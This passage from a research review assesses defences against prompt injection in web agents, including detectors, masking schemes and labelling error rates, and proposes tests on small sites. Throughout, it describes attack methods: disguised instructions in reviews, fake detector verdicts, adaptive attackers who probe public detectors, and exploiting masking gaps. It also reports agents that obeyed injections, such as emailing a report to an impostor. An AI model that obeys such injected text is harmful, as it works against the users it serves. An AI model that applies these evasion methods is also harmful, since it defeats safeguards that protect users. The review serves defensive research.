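New websites caused no trouble, although they were among the same agent's usual destinations and used the same eight styles of HTML. New positions on the page caused the most trouble. The kettle review may also be a hard case because its instruction is disguised as ordinary prose. Across the more than 20 detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared, accuracy was 74.6% for instructions disguised this way and 84.9% for blunt commands. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of attacked and harmless pages judged correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

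WebAgentGuard also performed worse outside its training data. On GPT-5's pages, its two versions detected 96.8% and 98.4% of attacks, with almost no false alarms. On fake pop-ups placed on popular real websites, they detected 70.6% and 90.2%, and their published accuracy and precision imply that they flagged 7% to 8% of harmless pages. They were also tested on two existing collections of attacks. They detected about 95% of attacks in the one that mostly uses forms asking for personal data, and about 87% in the one that uses pop-ups, emails and chat messages.

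In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame such results on training data that covers too few kinds of site. They say that earlier datasets consist mostly of general-purpose websites, which leaves detectors unreliable on email, messaging and social media. For their own detector, they collected pages from 709 of the most visited web addresses in 21 categories and added ten imitation platforms, such as a mail service and a social network. They then planted injections on these pages to produce about 177,000 examples.

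Their results support the diagnosis. A version of the detector trained only on the real websites detected 76% to 80% of the attacks in the collection with emails and messages. A version trained only on the imitation platforms detected 81% to 88% of fake pop-ups. The version trained on both detected at least 98.7% of each.

The finished WARD detected over 99.5% of attacks on 50 websites and six imitation platforms that were not in its training data, and had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It also detected every attack in four collections of attacks by other researchers. During ordinary WebArena tasks, it flagged 0.20% to 0.35% of steps, while WebAgentGuard flagged 5% to 14%. WARD took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds, less time than any of the agents it ran alongside. Its 50 test websites also came from lists of the most visited sites, so these results show little about how well it would work on a small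 shop's website with an unusual layout.

Comparisons between detectors are less reliable than these figures suggest. Two teams ran BrowseSafe on the same two collections of attacks and got nearly opposite results. Cao and colleagues report that it detected 95% of the attacks that use forms and none of those that use pop-ups, emails and messages. The paper on WebSentinel, another detector, reports 26% for the first collection and 90% for the second. The two teams may have prepared the pages differently. If such a difference can reverse a result, a developer who installs a detector in a different browser cannot count on the published rates.

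When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags harmless pages. The survey of Common Crawl found an injection on about one page in 124,000. At that frequency, a detector that flags 0.2% of harmless pages would raise about 250 false alarms for every real injection. The ratio may be lower in practice, because the survey's count is a minimum and attacks may be more common on the pages agents use most. But a user who has dismissed even dozens of false alarms is likely to dismiss a real one.

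### Locating the injected passage

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the injected passage, because a warning about a whole page does not tell the agent which part to avoid. It uses GPT-4o without further training. WebSentinel first extracts the parts of a page that past attacks have used, such as pop-ups, forms and comments. GPT-4o then compares each part with the rest of the page, checking, for example, whether a form duplicates an existing one or asks for sensitive data without good reason, and whether a pop-up's message fits the purpose of the page.

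For each of five kinds of attack, WebSentinel missed at most 1.2% of attacked pages, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of harmless pages. When it flagged a page, it nearly always picked out the right passage. In tests on attacks that use forms, it missed 50% of attacked pages when GPT-4o received each part on its own, without the rest of the page for comparison. Removing menus, scripts and unrelated comments beforehand cut the text by a factor of 11 and the running time by a factor of 6, but the team doesn't report the delay in seconds.

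WebSentinel's first stage can miss comments on unfamiliar sites. It uses GPT-4o to find pop-ups from a general description, and it finds forms by an HTML tag that every site uses. For comments, however, it relies on patterns written for particular sites, such as Reddit's class `comment__body` and GitLab's `note-body`. These patterns count as annotations. If the kettle shop puts its reviews in a class called `review-text` and no pattern matches it, WebSentinel will not extract or examine the malicious review. The high detection rate for planted comments was measured on Reddit and GitLab pages, for which WebSentinel already had patterns.

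A language model could find reviews from a general description, the way it finds pop-ups. But it would then have to read the reviewer's text to decide what to extract, which brings back the web entanglement problem.

### Resistance trained into the agent's own model

Training the agent's own model to resist injections needs no information about the site and adds no delay. Google trains Gemini on known attacks, and Zhang and colleagues describe similar training for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models. Chrome also uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model. One variant encodes the text so that an attacker cannot fake the end marker, but the encoding makes the text about a third longer. On a site without annotations, spotlighting has to cover the whole page, so a shop's own notices carry the same warning as its reviews.

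Outsiders can't easily judge how much this training helps because, as Zhang and colleagues note, many of the tests that developers cite in their model reports are private. Google's account of Chrome gives no success rate for attacks on Gemini. Chen and colleagues tested two older models without a detector. Attacks succeeded 84% to 97% of the time against a Browser Use agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro, and 17% to 37% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results show that models can differ greatly, but both models are long out of date.

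The MicroNet results on OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models come only from the six false-data attacks, which tested the models' own responses. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 77% to 80% of the time against two GPT-5.6 models and 40% to 53% of the time against three Claude models. With so few attacks, the difference between the two companies' models may not mean much.

The high rates are not surprising, because a model trained to ignore commands in reviews has none to ignore when a review falsely says that the kettle is silent. Google tells developers that even training against injections cannot guarantee safety inside the model, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic.

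### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the injection until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using methods including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

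Detectors are themselves exposed to prompt injection because they have to read the attacker's text. Cao and colleagues edited pages in their test set to include text that imitates a detector's "harmless" verdict. When they put this text in the HTML, the larger version of WebAgentGuard detected 23% of attacks instead of 85%. Chen and colleagues had tried a simpler attack, a direct order to report the page as safe, and found that it made little difference or even improved detection. The results are compatible because a direct order is itself a sign of an injection, while a fake verdict looks like the detector's normal output.

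WARD was trained against both problems. The first stage added examples of text aimed at the detector. In the second, another model rewrote attacks until some got past WARD, which was then trained on those successes. On new sites, an attacker allowed up to ten tries per case succeeded in 22–29% of cases before the second stage and 3–6% after it. This test favours WARD because it reused the attacker from training. But an attack system from another research group, which used a different model and worked on plain-text tasks, also succeeded against WARD only about 3% of the time, compared with 46% to 92% against three other detectors.

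WebSentinel reports a smaller test of this kind, in which an attacker had up to 20 rounds to improve each injection. The detector missed 2.0% of the revised attacks, compared with 0.7% before the revisions. As the injections became harder to detect, the share that would have redirected the agent fell from 64% to 6%.

These results are much better than those Nasr and colleagues report, but a patient attacker can still exploit a rate of 3% to 6%. The BrowseSafe and WARD models are public, so an attacker can run a copy, test thousands of reviews and post only one that passes. The attacker can also choose the shop and the goal that best suit the review.

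Some attacks contain little that a detector could recognise as malicious. In one that WARD missed, the user had asked for ten used bicycles under €200 from a German marketplace. The attacker added a box that looked like one of the site's own search features and listed ten invented bicycles in the requested format. The box contained no commands and no requests for anything sensitive. Cao and colleagues point out that a stricter detector would also flag many of the helpful boxes on legitimate sites. WARD may also miss changes to an image's pixels that are invisible to people but steer an agent reading a screenshot.

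People who build detectors mostly accept the objection and reply that a detector is one layer among several. Zhang and colleagues designed BrowseSafe as part of a larger system, and Parker describes Chrome's detector as valuable even though it cannot catch everything. This reply is strongest for unknown sites, because a developer who cannot get labels for thirty small shops, or cannot assume that the owners are honest, may have nothing else that examines the text on the shops' pages.

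A second layer adds less protection if the same text can defeat both layers. A malicious review written to fool Chrome's detector has no direct effect on the User Alignment Critic, which does not take the page's content as input. The attacker therefore needs an injection that gets past the detector and leads to an action the critic would approve as part of the task. The critic would probably block a change to the customer's email address, but an injection that leads the agent to buy a more expensive kettle might get past both layers. Only the user's confirmation step could then prevent the purchase.

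## What a labelling error costs, and how far the tests reach beyond popular sites

A model that labels an unfamiliar shop's pages will make some mistakes. A mistake that leaves part of a page unprotected does harm if an attacker can write there and the agent reads and obeys the text. Nikolić and colleagues tested whether the agent obeys by leaving a single element unmasked on GitLab.

### One missing label on GitLab

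The test used the strengthened WASP attacks, which put an instruction in the description of a GitLab issue, and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. In one version, UCM treated the issue description as trusted, while all its other labels stayed correct:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% ± 8 |
| UCM with the issue description unmasked | 6% ± 5 |
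| UCM with correct labels | 0% ± 0 |

Nikolić and colleagues conclude that one wrong label makes UCM only about as effective as a prompt-based defence. They suggest the rate stayed below 17% because UCM's instructions also warn the agent about malicious web content. Iqbal cites the same result as a reason not to rely on labels.

The margins of error are too wide to rank the middle two rows. Nikolić and colleagues do not state how many attempts they made, but there were 12 attacker goals, and the figures fit three runs of each, which would mean 6, 3, 2 and 0 successes in 36 attempts. At 95% confidence, two successes in 36 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 19%, a range that includes the results for the warning and for no defence. The difference between two successes and none could also be chance, so the zero is credible mainly because it follows from UCM's design. To have a four-in-five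 chance of telling 6% from 8%, an experiment would need about 2,500 attempts per defence. Telling 6% from 17% would take about 130.

The attacks were also not designed for an agent with one gap in its masking. Nine of the twelve used the same template, and a model rewrote the other three until they worked on the undefended agent. UCM's instructions tell the agent that the hidden parts of a page are untrusted, so an attacker who knew this could try to exploit the fact that the exposed text is not hidden.

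Newer models may follow instructions in exposed text less often. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest attacks against current Claude models with the provider's usual safety classifiers but no masking. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed against two, both times emailing a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable rate, and even a low rate matters when many agents read the same text. If a thousand agents read an exposed review and 6% follow its instructions, the reviewer hijacks about 60 of them.

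### An attacker needs only one gap

Suppose a site has k types of untrusted element, such as review texts, reviewers' names and buyers' questions, and the labeller misses each type with probability m. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one type is exposed is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>k</sup>

In UCM's own labelling tests, m was about 0.105 on GitLab and 0.069 on Booking.com. The table shows what these rates would mean for other sites, along with two lower rates for comparison:

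| Share of untrusted types missed | Site with 5 types | Site with 10 types | Site with 20 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5%, as on GitLab | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| 6.9%, as on Booking.com | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

A labeller that misses 1% of types would leave a gap on about one in ten sites that have ten types each. The average error rate understates the risk because an attacker can ignore the types that are masked and write only in one that isn't. To keep the chance of a gap below 5% on a site with 20 types, the labeller could miss no more than about one type in 390.

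The chance of a gap also grows with the number of sites. If the labeller misses 1% of types, and an agent compares kettles at thirty shops with ten types each, there is a 95% chance of a gap on at least one shop. An attacker would still need to have written something in that gap.

An attacker should not find it hard to locate the gap, because UCM's code is public and they can run the same labeller on the shop's page. The labeller's answers vary between runs, so the attacker's copy may miss different types from the user's. On Booking.com, the share of missed types had a margin of 3.5 percentage points over three runs. The attacker could run the labeller several times and put the injected text in the place it misses most often. A defender could also run it several times and mask everything that any run flags, although this would hide more of the shop's own content.

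The independence assumption is doubtful. The labeller missed no types on Reddit and about a tenth on GitLab, which suggests that errors cluster on difficult sites. Without independence, the chance that a site with k types has a gap can be as low as the miss rate m, if the labeller misses either every type on a site or none, and as high as km, if it never misses more than one type per site (or 100%, if km is larger than 1). For ten types, the range is 10.5% to 100% at GitLab's miss rate and 1% to 10% at a miss rate of 1%. Clustering reduces the number of sites with a gap but leaves more types exposed on each, which helps an attacker who can choose the site.

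Prismata has a similar problem. In Villa and Tan's survey, 8.7% of the untrusted paths with a control beneath them had no warning cue. Under the same assumption, a site with ten such paths has a 60% chance of having at least one without a cue. The attacker would still have to mislead the models that read that path.

### What hiding too much does to a task

The same formula gives a first estimate of how often over-masking would block a task. If a labeller hides a share h of the trusted elements and the task needs n of them, the chance that it hides at least one needed element is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. Successful runs of SA-CUA took 6.7 actions on the screen on average, so n = 7 is a reasonable guess. In Seip and colleagues' comparison, UCM's automatic labeller hid about 5% of trusted elements, which gives a 30% chance of blocking the task. SA-CUA hid 56.3% with the better of its two labelling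 models, which gives a 99.7% chance.

SA-CUA did far better than that, completing 50.5% of tasks on UCM's ten test websites, about 56% as many as the undefended agent, which completed 90.9%. If masking had caused all the extra failures, this would correspond to an 8% chance of hiding each of seven needed elements. The true figure may be lower, since some tasks failed because SA-CUA could not verify a value. Most hidden elements are probably text that the task doesn't need. The agent can also ask SA-CUA to reveal certain controls by name, or find another way to do the same thing. The share of trusted content a labeller hides is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks will fail, which can only be measured well by running them.

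Hiding too much is also easier to notice and correct than exposing too much. In one failure that Seip and colleagues describe, the agent cannot cancel a calendar event. This failure doesn't require an attacker, and the user knows that something went wrong and can cancel the event by hand. Failed attempts still use tokens, and runs in which the planner used up its turns consumed more than successful ones.

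### Which sites the researchers tested

The error rates in these calculations come from well-known sites. None of the main studies of annotation-free labelling and provenance samples the long tail:

| Measurement | Number of sites | Where the sites came from |
|---|---|---|
| UCM with one wrong label | 1 | A copy of GitLab |
| UCM's automatic labelling | 3 | Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab |
| SA-CUA's labelling | 18 web domains | Well-known sites and self-hosted copies of web applications |
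| Prismata's attack tests | A handful | WebArena's copies of a shop, a forum, GitLab and similar sites |
| Prismata's survey | 2,832 domains, plus Mind2Web's sites | The 10,000 most popular domains, and recorded browsing tasks |
| INTACT's crawl | 1,270, of which 1,091 were used for attacks | The 50,000 most popular sites |

Xavier's traffic curve implies that domains outside the top 10,000 receive about 41% of all visits, and those outside the top 50,000 about 29%. Iqbal and Villa and Tan used the Tranco ranking, which is compiled differently, so these shares are approximate.

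INTACT's crawl reaches furthest beyond popular sites. Iqbal drew up to 100 sites at random from each of fifteen subject categories, so most of them probably rank outside the top 10,000. Third parties accounted for 12.9% of the elements on an average page about society but 34.3% on an average news page, so a sample from one kind of site would not represent another well.

However, the crawl covered only landing pages, which rarely contain account settings or a long list of reviews. For the attack tests, Iqbal also excluded pages with fewer than 50 visible elements or fewer than ten possible targets, and a local plumber's homepage could easily fall below both limits.

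Villa and Tan's survey may also leave out small sites, even among the popular sites it covers. They used exactly 100 archived pages from each of the 2,832 domains they kept, so a shop with only twenty pages could not have been included.

SA-CUA exposed none of 6,467 untrusted free-text elements, but that count overstates the strength of the result because many of the elements share a template, and one good rule can cover hundreds of them. Counting by site is more cautious: if the 18 web domains had been a random sample, finding no leaks on any of them would be compatible with leaks on up to 15% of sites, at 95% confidence. Several of the domains also share a design, as Stack Overflow does with the other Stack Exchange sites, and the pages from Python's documentation contained no untrusted elements.

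Iqbal adds that self-hosted copies of websites lack the live third-party scripts that make real pages hard to label. WebArena's shop runs on widely used software and has realistic data, but no advertising network inserts content into its pages.

### What may be different on a small site

Small sites could be easier to label than popular ones, because a shop with one standard review box gives a labeller fewer chances to make a mistake than Booking.com does. But several features that the tests hardly covered would make labelling harder or break an assumption, and the studies do not measure how common these features are on low-traffic sites.

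**Class names and headings.** A small shop built with a page editor might call every box `block` and lack even the few meaningful attributes that helped UCM's labeller on Booking.com. The labeller would then have to rely almost entirely on nesting and text lengths, and Prismata might find no cue above the reviews. Villa and Tan count on modern conventions to supply such cues, but those conventions have less effect on a page written fifteen years ago and never revised.

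Some pages draw their text and buttons onto a canvas, a single element whose contents do not appear as separate elements in the DOM. A selector can hide the whole canvas or none of it. SA-CUA masks by default, so an injection drawn on a canvas should stay hidden from its agent, along with everything else drawn there.

A component, such as a third-party review widget, can keep its elements in a separate tree called a shadow DOM. Ordinary CSS selectors do not reach inside it, so UCM would need to mask the whole widget or handle the inner tree separately. INTACT does not yet record changes inside shadow DOMs. Custom elements often contain them, and if a site declares no roles for its custom elements, INTACT would make a harmless custom "Buy now" button unusable.

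SA-CUA's patterns for prices and dates accept currency signs but almost no other characters outside the basic Latin set, so dates written in Japanese or Arabic characters stay masked unless another rule uncovers them. Similarly, SA-CUA recognises cookie banners made by known consent-management companies but relies on the labeller for banners that small sites write themselves.

If a shop has its own web address but loads its scripts from a commerce platform's address, INTACT treats the platform as a third party, and the user might have to approve a click on the shop's own "Buy now" button. INTACT found few such interruptions on popular sites, but small sites often use rented platforms.

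Prismata's lowest estimate of its unguarded cases leaves out 79 links, partly because Villa and Tan assume that following a link within a site never changes anything. Old sites are the most likely to break this assumption, but some modern ones may too, because only 57 of the 79 are plain HTML links. The other 22 are elements with the role of a link, and a script may decide what clicking them does. Counting those 22 as possible dangers raises the lowest estimate from 15 paths to 37.

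### How agents perform on unfamiliar sites

Mind2Web, which supplied half the pages for Prismata's survey, was designed partly to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar sites. It has more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) describes its three tests:

- *Cross-task* uses new tasks on websites that the agent saw in training.
- *Cross-website* uses websites that were absent from training, but on familiar subjects such as travel or shopping.
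- *Cross-domain* uses whole subject areas that were absent from training. ("Domain" here means a subject area, of which Mind2Web has 31 according to *Beyond Domains* (2026), and not a web address.)

This division is useful for testing an agent trained on Mind2Web's own examples. It is less informative about a labeller built on a general-purpose model, which may have seen any of the 137 sites in its original training. Such a model could know from that training where Booking.com shows reviews, but know nothing comparable about a small shop's site with few visitors.

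Recent agents still fail many web tasks, at least when they run on small models. *StructAgent* (2026), an agent that keeps a verified record of its progress, completed 47.3% of Mind2Web tasks with a nine-billion-parameter open model and 52.3% with a larger one. The best competing agent completed 46.0% with the smaller model. That 1.3-point gap is weak evidence that StructAgent is better, because a model judged which runs had succeeded, and *Beyond Domains* found that one such judge agreed with people about 85% of the time. The scores also combine different kinds of task, and the strongest current models may do much better.

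*StructAgent* gained most on information-finding tasks. It was weaker on shopping, travel and entertainment, where each site has its own sequence of steps, widgets and pop-ups. Shopping and travel sites also tend to mix sellers' and customers' text with controls that spend money, so a defence has to work well on the sites where agents already struggle.

Some sites are missing from such tests because they block agents. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trained agents on imitations of real websites and tested them on sites other than the originals. It excluded tasks on live sites that blocked its agents, which left 220 tasks. INTACT's crawl also lost 45 of 1,386 pages to bot blocks or challenges. The sites that remain may be more uniform than the web as a whole.

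All these scores measure whether an agent can finish a task, where mistakes are easier to notice than in labelling. An agent that clicks the wrong button often sees an unexpected page and can try again, but a labeller that leaves a review unmasked gets no sign of its mistake. In tests of injection detection, at least, BrowseSafe's performance fell only slightly on new websites and more when injections appeared in new positions on the page.

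The closest evidence about labelling comes from a test in which Seip and colleagues took SA-CUA's rules for one kind of page and applied them to another kind on the same site. The rules exposed 2.7% of untrusted free text on public sites and 5.8% on self-hosted copies. SA-CUA itself does not reuse rules this way, but the result shows that a small change in layout can break a rule that worked perfectly on the page it was written for.

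### A test on randomly chosen small sites

A better test would start with a random sample of sites outside the 250,000 most visited. Researchers would keep those that display text from customers, sellers or advertisers, and record each site's language, platform and approximate age. They would also need to report which sites blocked their browser, instead of replacing them with easier ones.

People would then label several pages from each site without seeing the defence's output. The main result would be the share of sites on which the defence exposes at least one place where an outsider can write. If researchers found no exposed places on 59 randomly chosen sites, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of comparable sites have one. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 sites with no exposed places.

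The labelling is a manageable amount of work. Villa and Tan's expert needed about an hour per page, so labelling four pages from each site would take 236 hours for 59 sites and about 1,200 hours for 299. A second person should label at least some of the pages independently, because Nikolić and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues wrote very different numbers of rules for GitLab.

The next tests should use attackers who have the defence's code, can run its labeller, and can revise their text after each failure. These attackers should have only the powers of a real reviewer, seller or advertiser, but be free to choose where on the page to write. Testing the agent with several models would separate the defence's contribution from the model's own resistance. The same agents should also attempt ordinary tasks on the same sites, to measure how much the masking reduces their performance.

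Planting attacks on strangers' live shops would be wrong, so the researchers would have to use saved copies. A saved page cannot process an order or change an email address. For those tasks, the researchers could install the software that small shops commonly use, with a range of themes and review widgets, and create their own customer accounts. Returning to the original sites after six months would show how many labels were still correct after a redesign.
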